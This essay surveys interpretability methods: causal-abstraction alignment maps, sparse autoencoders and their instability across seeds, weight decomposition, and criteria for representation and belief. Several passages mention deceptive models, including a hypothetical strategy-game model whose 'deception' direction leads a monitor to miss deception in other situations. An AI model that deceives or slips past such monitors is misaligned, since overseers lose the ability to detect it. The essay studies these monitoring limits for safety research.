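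The most complex map could even match an algorithm to an untrained network with random weights, scoring over 80% in the best of five runs. Simpler maps gradually did better as the network trained.

The researchers repeated the test with the Mary-and-John task on Pythia language models, which have published copies from different stages of training. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person's name. At the middle layer, a non-linear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the algorithm still fitted them after full training, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late training confined these small models' activity to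 fewer directions, which made information harder for the map to extract.

These networks can't do the task, which breaks the theorem's fifth assumption, so the proof doesn't explain their scores. But the score counts only answers given after a swap, so a network that fails the task on its own can still score perfectly because of the map. If a map this flexible scored well for an algorithm with a variable called "intends to deceive", the score alone would be no evidence that the network intends to deceive.

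A low score can also be misleading. Sutter and colleagues tested five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different random starting points. One learned the task but did not align with the algorithm, even under a non-linear map. They attribute this mainly to the map being poorly trained.

### Rocks as computers

Philosophers had already met this problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. One early answer was that an object performs a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that changes in one match changes in the other. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this definition is far too permissive. As *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) summarises his argument, the definition implies that every ordinary open physical system runs every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set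 of states.

Suppose a rock passes through three temperatures as it warms in the sun, and we want to interpret it as running a machine that goes from "on" to "off" and back to "on". We can define "on" as "the rock is at the first or third temperature" and "off" as "the rock is at the second". Under these definitions, the rock goes through the right states in the right order. Putnam used this kind of argument against the theory that mental states are computational states. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) credits him with doing more than any other philosopher to establish that theory, and treats his 1988 book as his public rejection of it. John Searle argued in 1992 that an object's physics alone does not make it a manipulator of symbols.

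David Chalmers answered that a computation involves more than a single sequence of states. The system must also be set up so that it would have responded correctly to other inputs, a requirement that *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) describes as counterfactual support. Our rock fails this requirement because it would have behaved the same way if the machine had received another input. Chalmers also divided a computation's state into components. Each component must correspond to a different part of the object, and those parts must affect one another in the right way. However, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a reply from Putnam's side that even the full set of counterfactual relations can be mapped onto an object, as long as we may define its states however we like.

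Geiger and colleagues see the theorem about neural networks as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. Interchange interventions test what would happen if a variable had a different value, and each variable has its own entries in the translated list. The network therefore passes the kind of test that Chalmers wanted, yet every algorithm still fits, because the arbitrary definitions are now in $\phi$. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's conclusion in one respect, since it requires the network to perform the task and so doesn't imply that rocks are computers. But researchers usually want to know *which* algorithm a working network uses, and they can't determine that if the map is unrestricted.

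Geiger and colleagues respond by defining implementation relative to a class of allowed translations. They show why the class matters with a circuit that records $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$, the final answer, but doesn't separately record $B_2$, whether the second pair matches. The answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or neither does, so $B_2$ is true exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. We can therefore translate $D_1$ and $D_2$ into $B_1$ and $B_2$, and back, without losing information. But to change $B_1$ and leave $B_2$ alone, we have to change both $D_1$ and $D_2$.

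Many people would deny that this circuit follows the three-step algorithm, because no part of it checks the second pair. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that matching effects under intervention don't show where in a network each variable is represented. Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, and even to allow any translation. If explaining a system means knowing how to control it and what would happen under different interventions, a perfect translation supplies both. They add that a true claim of implementation may still explain very little.

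That concession matters because control through an arbitrary map may teach us nothing about the network. To build the map in the proof, we would need to know the algorithm's answer for every combination of inputs, and which activity would make the network give that answer. We could then make the network give any algorithm's answers without learning how it normally produces its own.

### Allow only linear maps

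The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. A linear map combines neurons with the same weights on every input, so it can't handle each input separately, as a lookup table does. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has only 120 independent parameters, far too few to store a million examples.

Linear maps can also distinguish between algorithms when we know which one a network uses. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to look at three pairs and answer "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. There are two natural ways to do this:

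- **And-Or-And:** check whether the first and middle pairs both match, check whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answer "yes" if either check succeeds.
- **And-Or:** check whether the middle pair matches, check whether the first or last pair matches, and answer "yes" if both checks succeed.

The two algorithms always give the same answer when run normally, but they can give different answers when an intermediate result is changed. If all three pairs match, every check succeeds and both algorithms answer "yes". Changing one check to a failure leaves the answer at "yes" in And-Or-And but changes it to "no" in And-Or. Sutter and colleagues trained a separate network to follow each algorithm, then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives approximate scores at the second layer.

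| Network trained to follow | Map | Score for And-Or-And | Score for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or linear | 100% | 75% |
| And-Or | Identity or linear | 65% | 100% |
| Either one | Non-linear | Near 100% | Near 100% |

With the identity and linear maps, only the right algorithm fit each network, but with the non-linear map both did. This supports the restriction. However, the experiment favoured simple maps, because the researchers had trained each network to keep the algorithm's variables in particular sets of neurons, where even the identity map was enough to find them. The result shows that linear maps work when a network stores its variables in a simple way, but not that ordinarily trained networks do so.

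Restricting the search to linear maps is therefore an assumption about how neural networks store variables. If a linear search fails, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may store the variables in a form that linear maps can't isolate. In the pairs puzzle, scores fell in the third layer with linear maps but not with non-linear ones. The network may still have had the variables there in a more complicated form, or the non-linear map may have computed them itself. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be.

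The theory has some support. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear directions for variables in arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and other tasks, and they know of no study showing that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. It also makes sense to look for linear directions first if later parts of a network can easily use information that lies along them. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while non-linear scores were near perfect from the start.

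There is also evidence against treating the linear representation hypothesis as a law. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, learned to repeat symbols by storing each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Linear maps can't separate the positions. Many of the studies that support the hypothesis also searched only for linear structure, so they were unlikely to find any other kind. On the Mary-and-John task, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task themselves.

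Some researchers build the restriction into their definitions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* counts something as a representation only if linear maps of limited size connect it to the network's activity in both directions. This prevents the trivial results, but it isn't evidence that networks store information that way. Earlier researchers had the same trouble with probes, small models trained to decode a property from a network's activity. A powerful probe may memorise the property instead of finding it in the activity. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or how its accuracy grows with its complexity, but they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

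### Ask the mapping to predict something new

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on prediction, because we rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed. Suppose a child solves the pairs puzzle with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the three-step algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to solve a puzzle with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, we should doubt that $B_2$ ever stood for sameness in general. The philosopher Nicholas Shea had similarly argued that we are justified in attributing representations to a system only when they play a central part in how it generalises.

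A further test by Sutter and colleagues weakens the most striking result, the non-linear map's success on an untrained model. In the main Pythia experiment, the sentences used to test the map were new, but they could include names from its training sentences. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model it still scored perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. The trained model therefore contained something that carried over to new names, while the earlier success with the untrained model had apparently depended on familiar ones.

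Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used causal variables to predict whether a language model would answer correctly. They tried two methods on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One checks whether the model is using the key variables on a given input, and the other predicts from the variables' values. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, where prediction is more useful, they beat methods based on features with no established causal role. In one task, for example, the model must say whether a price lies between two numbers, and an unfamiliar input might give the price in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues interpret the results as showing, roughly, that a model succeeds when it fits the new input into an algorithm it already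 has.

This is good evidence that causal variables can be informative beyond the examples used to find them. But Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so their results don't show whether a flexible map fitted to the wrong algorithm would predict any worse.

Testing on new inputs has also not yet separated rival algorithms in the cases where that would help most. The non-linear maps for And-Or-And and And-Or were tested on new examples, and both algorithms passed in both networks. Those examples came from the same random process as the training examples, so less similar ones might have ruled out the wrong algorithm, as new names did for the untrained model. So far, testing on new inputs is better at catching a map that has memorised its examples than at choosing between two algorithms for a working network.

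Researchers must also decide which new inputs belong to the task. If a model compares prices correctly in dollars but not in lira, it may lack a general procedure for comparing prices, or it may have one that the lira price never reaches. An interchange intervention, which here replaces the relevant activity with the model's activity on the same price in dollars, could help tell these apart. If the model then answers correctly, the comparison itself probably works, and the fault is in how the model processes lira.

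## Are features properties of the network or of the method that extracts them?

To look for a variable inside a network, a researcher first has to think of it, and nobody can think of everything a language model might represent. Researchers can avoid this problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They then work out what each direction stands for. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, mention directions that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to Hebrew script and to sycophantic phrases. Researchers usually call these directions features, but they disagree about whether the model itself has them.

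Some researchers hoped that a long enough list would contain every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that such a list might let someone check that a model will never lie, but that this hope presupposes one objective way to divide a network into features. It also depends on what is sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network computes with is a direction and each direction stands for something a person could understand on its own. A weaker claim, that many properties of text have a direction, has good support but doesn't make the list complete. For example, a loop counter in an ordinary program matters to the computation without standing for anything in the input or output. A chess program that chooses a move by searching ahead may not store a reason for its choice anywhere.

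### Building the list

The autoencoder takes the activity $x$ at one place in the model, for one token at a time, and processes it in two steps:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the first step, the encoder gives every item on the list a strength, and ReLU turns negative strengths into 0. In the second, the decoder multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds up the results. The sum $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to reproduce $x$. Training adjusts both steps to minimise

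$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength, which keeps most items switched off. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Another common type of autoencoder, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each token.

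The analyst makes several decisions before training starts. Adding up directions assumes that features combine linearly, much as a linear alignment map does. The analyst also sets the length of the list and the value of $\lambda$ or $k$, which controls how many items may describe one token. The choice of text matters too. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical model that never saw Wikipedia during training. An autoencoder trained on that model's activity while it processes Wikipedia might still produce an item for Wikipedia's citation style, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to learn a feature for that style.

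The invented network with two neurons shows how these decisions can change the result. Its activity on four kinds of sentence fits two lists equally well. The first has one item for past tense, in the direction (1, 1), and one for questions, in the direction (1, −1). The second uses the same two directions and adds (1, 0).

| Sentence | Neurons | Strengths with two items | Strengths with three items |
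|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense statement | (2, 2) | 2.8, 0 | 2.8, 0, 0 |
| Present-tense question | (2, −2) | 0, 2.8 | 0, 2.8, 0 |
| Past-tense question | (4, 0) | 2.8, 2.8 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Present-tense statement | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Total strength | | 11.3 | 9.7 |

Both lists reproduce the activity exactly, and a simple encoder can produce either set of strengths. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-4)$ gives 4 for the past-tense question and 0 for the other sentences. But the longer list has a smaller penalty, so training would favour it if there were room for a third item. The longer list has separate items for past-tense statements and past-tense questions rather than a single item for past tense, so removing the item for statements would leave the tense of questions unchanged.

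The activity alone doesn't show which list is closer to how the network works, but later layers might. If one of them adds the two neurons' activity and uses the sum to choose verb endings, the network treats past tense as a single property, however the autoencoder represents it.

### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random numbers, and a "seed" determines which ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Both used the same part of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, and the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Each autoencoder produced a list of 32,768 features.

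The lists have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs items to maximize their total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted an item as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoders as when they compared decoders, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the items were shared. For a list of about 131,000 items from the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

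Many of the unshared items were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automated test. Its closest available match in the other list responded to fragments inside longer words. With nine seeds, about 35% of the items in a typical list, or more than 11,000, still had no match in any of the other eight.

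Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can achieve much better agreement, and should measure it routinely. They propose the average similarity of the pairs in the best possible pairing $M$ of two lists with $n$ items each:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{n}\max_M\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_j\rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the directions of an item from each list. TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This score isn't directly comparable to the 42%, because an average of 0.80 could mean that four fifths of the items match perfectly or that all of them match fairly well. Song and colleagues also used half as many items, studied another part of the model, and chose the settings that gave each type of autoencoder its highest consistency. The two teams do disagree about TopK. Song and colleagues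 found it among the most consistent types, while Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than the types trained with a penalty. Stability seems to depend on the details of training as well as on the type of autoencoder.

Rare features are also much less similar across runs than common ones. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the rarest features, active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most common had 0.96. A feature for a dangerous but unusual behaviour would probably be among the rare ones, which are least likely to match between two runs.

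In principle, only one list may be possible. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem under which two lists must be identical except for the order and scale of their items. It requires that different combinations of up to $k$ items never add up to the same activity, that both autoencoders reproduce the activity exactly, and that the data contain a suitable set of examples. For a list of $d$ items, the size of that set is

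$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

With 16,384 items and only two active at a time, this comes to about $3.6\times10^{16}$ examples, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Two lists might agree with far less data, since the theorem doesn't give the minimum amount needed. The theorem also takes $d$ and $k$ as given, so it can't help us choose between the two-item and three-item lists for the invented network.

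Two runs can both recover the true features and still disagree with each other. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders that each learned a list of 160 items. Each list matched the true features well, with a score of 0.95, but two such lists scored only 0.77 against each other. The autoencoders had twice as many items as there were true features, and different runs could use the extra items differently.

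Across several models and types of autoencoder, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each item was to reappear in a run with a different seed. The stable items contributed most of what was needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare patterns in the surface form of the text, but they weren't just noise. In an artificial example with known features, the data determined a small space of directions that different runs all found, while the seed determined how each run divided it up, as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper.

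So an autoencoder can do its job well with features that another run wouldn't produce. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

### A longer list

If autoencoders found a network's basic units, a longer list of features should add units that a shorter one had missed and leave the others unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-2 small with eight lists of between 768 and 98,304 features. The paper calls a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

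They inserted items from a longer list into a shorter one and measured the error. Some insertions lowered the error, which meant the shorter list had been missing something. Others raised it because the shorter list already covered what the item contributed, and the sum now counted it twice. The 1,536-item list had 657 items with no close counterpart in the 768-item list, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other items were more specific versions of items in the shorter list, and some resembled several of those items at once.

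Leask and colleagues then trained an autoencoder to rebuild the directions in a 49,152-item list from a list of just 2,304. It rewrote the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of items from the smaller list, including ones for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. To check that such breakdowns made sense, they showed a language model the descriptions of the smaller-list items in a breakdown and asked which of five larger-list items they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

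We would expect this if longer lists give common combinations their own item, as the three-item list did for past-tense questions. But the ingredients accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. The Einstein item may therefore contain something beyond science, fame and Germany, and the experiment doesn't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several lengths and choosing the best one for the task.

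### Assuming the right shape

The type of autoencoder also limits which concepts can have an item of their own. For example, two concepts might appear as groups of dots on a sheet of paper, one close to the centre and the other further out in the same direction. With ReLU, an item is active for everything on one side of a straight line. A line can separate the outer group from everything else, but any line that separates the inner group from the centre leaves both groups on the same side.

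Hindupur and colleagues ran a similar test with artificial two-dimensional data. They scored items by F1, which is 1 if an item responds to every example of a concept and to nothing else.

| Type of autoencoder | Concept that a line can separate | Concept that no line can separate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and a variant called JumpReLU | 1.0 | At most 0.5 |
| TopK | Fairly low | Fairly low |
| SpaDE, the team's own design | 1.0 | 1.0 |

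SpaDE activates items according to how close the network's activity is to learned points, so an item can respond to a small region instead of everything on one side of a line.

TopK had a different weakness in a second experiment, where the five concepts needed between 6 and 126 dimensions. It uses the same number of items for every input, and it explained 80% of the variation within a concept only when that number exceeded the number of dimensions the concept needed. The other types could use more items for concepts that needed more dimensions.

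These concepts are artificial clusters that never overlap, so they are simpler than most concepts in text. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can miss a concept that is plainly in the data because the concept's shape doesn't match what the autoencoder assumes. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that concepts lie at different distances from its learned points, and Hindupur and colleagues don't present SpaDE as the best design for every purpose.

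Some concepts have no obvious number of items. Researchers have found that language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts two ways to represent such a shape. A list may contain a few directions that together span the space containing the circle, or it may contain points along the circle. We might therefore find an item for each day, or find none, even if the model represents the week the same way in both cases.

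### Features in a network that has learned nothing

A list of features can also look convincing even when the network has learned nothing for it to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained autoencoders on both the ordinary and the randomised models.

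To score each feature, the researchers had a language model describe what activated it, then use that description to judge whether marked words in other passages were the ones that activated it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained version scored better than the randomised ones. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers fed the network fresh random numbers for every occurrence of every word, which shows that it was possible to fail the test.

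One likely explanation is that the text already has the structure an autoencoder is designed to find. Most words are rare, so a few of them can describe any passage, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. A feature that responds to one unusual word could then be a real property of the network's activity even though the network didn't learn it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each item. In the trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomised models, items in every layer responded to only one or a few. This suggests that autoencoders detect learned structure, but we can't tell from the usual scores which items reflect it.

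### Neurons, weights and roles

Neurons may depend on fewer choices than the items an autoencoder finds, because nobody has to choose how many neurons there are or train a second network to find them. Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but they still dispute how often this happens.

The answer can depend on how we read a neuron's activity. Neuron 2 in the invented network is positive only for past-tense statements and negative only for present-tense questions, so it identifies both if we treat the two signs separately, even though it looked uninformative about tense and questions before. Neuron 1's activity exceeds 2 only for past-tense questions. These are exactly the three items in the longer list. Neither this reading of the neurons nor the longer list includes a unit for past tense, whereas the shorter list does.

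Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide a model's weights instead of its activity. They write each table of weights as a sum of simple components, each of which reads the activity along one direction and writes along another. Training pushes the components towards four goals:

- Together, they should add up to the original weights.
- The model should need as few of them as possible on any one input.
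- It should still work if someone removes any combination of the components it doesn't need.
- Each component should be as simple as possible.

In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method could use up to 38,912 components and used 9,972. The model needed about 205 of them for a typical token. When Braun and colleagues varied the limit from half to four times its original size, the number of components used stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate the computation of an MLP, used more features when they were allowed more.

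The third goal explains the difference. Suppose the method created a separate component for past-tense questions alongside components for past tense and for questions. On a past-tense question, the method could mark only the new component as necessary. But training also tests the network with the other components partly or fully switched on. They would respond to the sentence too, so the network would process its tense twice and the output would be wrong. Autoencoder training doesn't include this test.

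This is good evidence that the method avoids one kind of dependence on list length. It doesn't show that another run would find the same components, since a run could find the same number of components but different ones. The components also failed hard versions of the removal test. A 20-step search for the most harmful combination of unneeded components changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, but a 320-step search changed them by 40.2. The analyst also still has to define "simple", and Braun and colleagues are not confident that they chose the best way to encourage simplicity.

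Most of the components that determine where attention goes had weight in every attention head of their layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this is only weak evidence that the heads work together. If the heads do work together, a circuit that lists whole heads divides the computation in the wrong places.

The most structured alternative comes from cognitive science. Adding one direction for each word can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because the sum is the same in any order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes that networks combine each word, called a filler, with a role, such as subject or object:

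$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying each number in the filler's representation by each number in the role's. "Cats" as subject therefore gets a different representation from "cats" as object, but both are built from the same representation of "cats". A sparse autoencoder might need a separate feature for every combination of filler and role.

To test the idea, researchers choose a set of roles, fit this equation to a network's activity, and then replace the original activity with the result. One experiment used networks that reverse a list of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. Counting only from the end of the list worked almost as well, and counting only from the beginning worked badly. The success of counting from both ends didn't come merely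 from having more numbers to adjust, because it used 21 possible roles and did better than a scheme with 729, in which a letter's role was the pair of letters around it.

The experimenter has to think of the roles, which gives up the main advantage of an autoencoder. A good fit also doesn't show which roles the network uses. If a network recorded only positions from the beginning, an equation with positions from both ends could still fit it perfectly, because the positions from the end could have no effect on the result.

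### When agreement is evidence

Two methods can agree because both have found something in the network or because they share an assumption. Paulo and Belrose give an example involving Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Another team had used the collection to match features between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the developers that every autoencoder in it had started from the same seed, so some of the agreement between layers was probably due to the shared starting point.

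Agreement between seeds has a similar limitation. Autoencoders trained with different seeds still share a dictionary size, a sparsity penalty and training text. If they all learn a separate feature for past-tense questions, the sparsity penalty may be the reason. It would be more informative if a method that decomposes the network's weights, without using a dictionary of activation directions, identified the same unit.

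We also need to know whether the result changes when the network does. The autoencoders' explanation scores often barely changed when Heap and colleagues randomised the weights, so high scores aren't evidence that the network learned anything. How well the role-filler equations work does depend on the network. Counting from the beginning of the list generally worked better for networks that copy letters, and counting from the end for networks that reverse them, as the tasks would suggest. The experimenters supplied the same possible roles in both cases, so the difference must have come from the networks.

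The blog post with the Wikipedia example suggests a more direct test. Researchers would take five directions from an autoencoder and five made-up directions with similar properties, then try to tell the two sets apart without the dataset, for example by looking at the model's weights. If the network computes with the autoencoder's directions, its weights should interact with them differently than with the made-up ones. If nobody can find a difference, the autoencoder's directions may describe the text more than the network.

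### What activates a feature and what it does

The encoder determines what activates an item, and the decoder determines what the item adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually label items by the text that activates them most strongly, but an item's causal role depends on what it adds. Grouping items by what activates them can therefore produce different groups than grouping them by what they add.

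Suppose one feature responds to messages from children and another to messages about bereavement, and both make a chatbot's answers gentler. The two belong together if features are grouped by their effects, even though the messages that activate them have little in common. Someone who wanted to make the chatbot blunter would need to find both, but a search for features that respond to messages from children would turn up only one.

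In a more worrying hypothetical case from the blog post, a model plays strategy games, and an autoencoder finds a direction that is active whenever the model deceives an opponent. The label "deception" is accurate for the text that the researchers examined, because the examples in those games happen to lie along one direction, but the model's deception comes from a more general feature for power dynamics. A monitor that relies on the "deception" direction would therefore miss deception in other situations.

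For very similar items, the distinction may make little difference. When Leask and colleagues compared two of their lists, the similarity of two items' directions predicted well how similarly they activated, at least when it was above 0.5. However, an item's direction shows only what it adds to the reconstruction, and later layers may amplify that contribution, cancel it or leave it unused. Braun and colleagues therefore measure how strongly a weight component responds to an input separately from whether it is needed, because other parts can suppress the effect of a component that responds strongly.

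Researchers therefore have to intervene on the model to group features by their effects. Barez and colleagues recommend three checks: whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether its effects match the concept without bringing in others. These checks come closer to describing a feature's causal role than a label based on text does, but the results still depend on which effects researchers measure. If we recorded only whether the chatbot refused a request, the items for children and bereavement might appear to do nothing.

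### Finding what nobody was looking for

An autoencoder can be useful even if its list of features isn't unique. Paulo and Belrose defend it as a practical way to divide up a model's activity. It can produce a feature for a concept that no researcher would have thought to test. For example, autoencoders trained on vision models produced a feature for the shadows of dogs. Experiments can then show whether the feature's direction affects the model's behaviour, and the results don't depend on whether another autoencoder would have produced the same direction.

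Song and colleagues accept that a single run is useful for exploration, but they hold research that supports a safety claim to a higher standard. If each run produces different features, researchers have to relabel them every time, and circuits built from them are hard to replicate. They also argue that a decomposition is more useful to science when its features are stable. That seems right for research that builds on earlier lists of features, though a feature could also be stable because all the autoencoders share an assumption that produces it.

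The lack of a unique list of features is another reason for caution when a search for a feature finds nothing. More than a third of the features in a typical list were missing from eight others, so a deception feature absent from one list might appear in another. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to describe an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition and to report how stable they are across seeds.

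## When interpretability reports a belief or a trait, what has been found?

To explain how a model completes a sentence with "Mary", researchers need a description of the task and a way to score the answers. To find a model's belief that Paris is in France, they also need a theory of what beliefs are. The output alone isn't enough evidence of a belief, because a model that writes "Paris is in France" could believe it, be repeating a common phrase or be playing a character. Researchers use the theory to list what a belief has to do, then look for a component that does those things.

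The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes two things that researchers call "features". One is what the network represents, such as dogs (or perhaps only fluffy things), which philosophers call the content. The other is the part of the network that represents it, such as a neuron or a direction, which they call the vehicle. Researchers can correctly identify a vehicle but be wrong about its content. For example, a direction may reliably change a model's answers without representing truth.

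### When does activity represent something?

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions under which a network's activity represents a property of its input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural:

1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
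3. Possible error: the activity could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The first condition has a standard measure. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ is the activity, the information one carries about the other is

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z\mid h)$ is what remains once we know the activity. If half of all subjects are plural, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Activity that always reveals the number carries 1 bit, and unrelated activity carries none. In practice, researchers show that the information is there by training a probe to decode it.

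To test whether a model uses some information, a researcher erases it and checks whether the model does worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "The man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model switches to "was", that isn't evidence that it was using number, even if "was" is a worse answer. Nobody knows exactly how later layers decode the activity, so ideally the erasure prevents every plausible probe from recovering the information and leaves other properties unchanged.

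As an example of how a representation could be wrong, Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model from Google, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If a researcher changes BERT's internal activity to indicate a noun and BERT then accepts the sentence, the original activity misrepresented the word.

Harding calls this notion of representation task-relative, which makes it similar to Cummins's notion of function. The analyst chooses the task, the other properties to hold constant, and how large an effect must be to count. Harding also accepts that when two properties nearly always occur together, there may be no fact about which one the activity represents.

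Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks that a representation tied to one task explains too little. A map of Toronto explains how its owner can get between any two points in the city, not just from the railway station to a shopping centre. Yetman therefore asks whether a state supports reliable behaviour related to a property across many tasks, and drops the third condition, that the state could be wrong. A map with correct motorways and incorrect side streets works perfectly for a driver who stays on the motorways, so errors in a representation need not explain failures. The analyst still has to specify the property, but it is harder to choose one just to suit the result when it must explain success on many tasks.

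### What more does a belief need?

A model could represent that a sentence's subject is plural without believing anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | "True" and "true and easy to check online" may match on every test sentence |
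| Coherence | Paraphrases get the same verdict and negations the opposite one | "Most Westerners believe it" may be coherent too |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding the state works across subjects | What counts as one way depends on the available methods |
| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | Nobody knows the model's overall algorithm |

To test whether a model uses a state as a belief, researchers can change the state and see whether the model makes worse decisions. In one hypothetical example, a model recommends an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. But a deceptive model also does better with true beliefs, so researchers can't always predict how the output should change.

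Herrmann and Levinstein want a state to play the role of belief in the model and also to be useful to people interpreting the model. They choose accuracy over reasonableness as a criterion partly for the sake of those people, because reasonableness is much harder to test. But someone who grew up surrounded by false information could have reasonable beliefs that are mostly wrong, and so could a model. A model trained on carefully selected falsehoods could therefore have beliefs and still fail the accuracy test.

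Uniformity depends even more on the researchers. If a model encodes simple sentences as true or false in early layers and complicated ones in later layers, researchers who probe only one layer will find no uniform belief. If they had a good theory of which layer to examine for each sentence, they could count the same model, with the same weights, as having one.

### A direction for truth

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activity. The probes were very accurate on statements such as "Penguins can fly", but the data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

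Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later made a better case. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, they found that probes trained on one set of statements worked on others, and that changing a model's activity could make it treat false statements as true. They concluded that large enough models represent truth along a linear direction. However, probes handled negated sentences well only if they had been trained on some.

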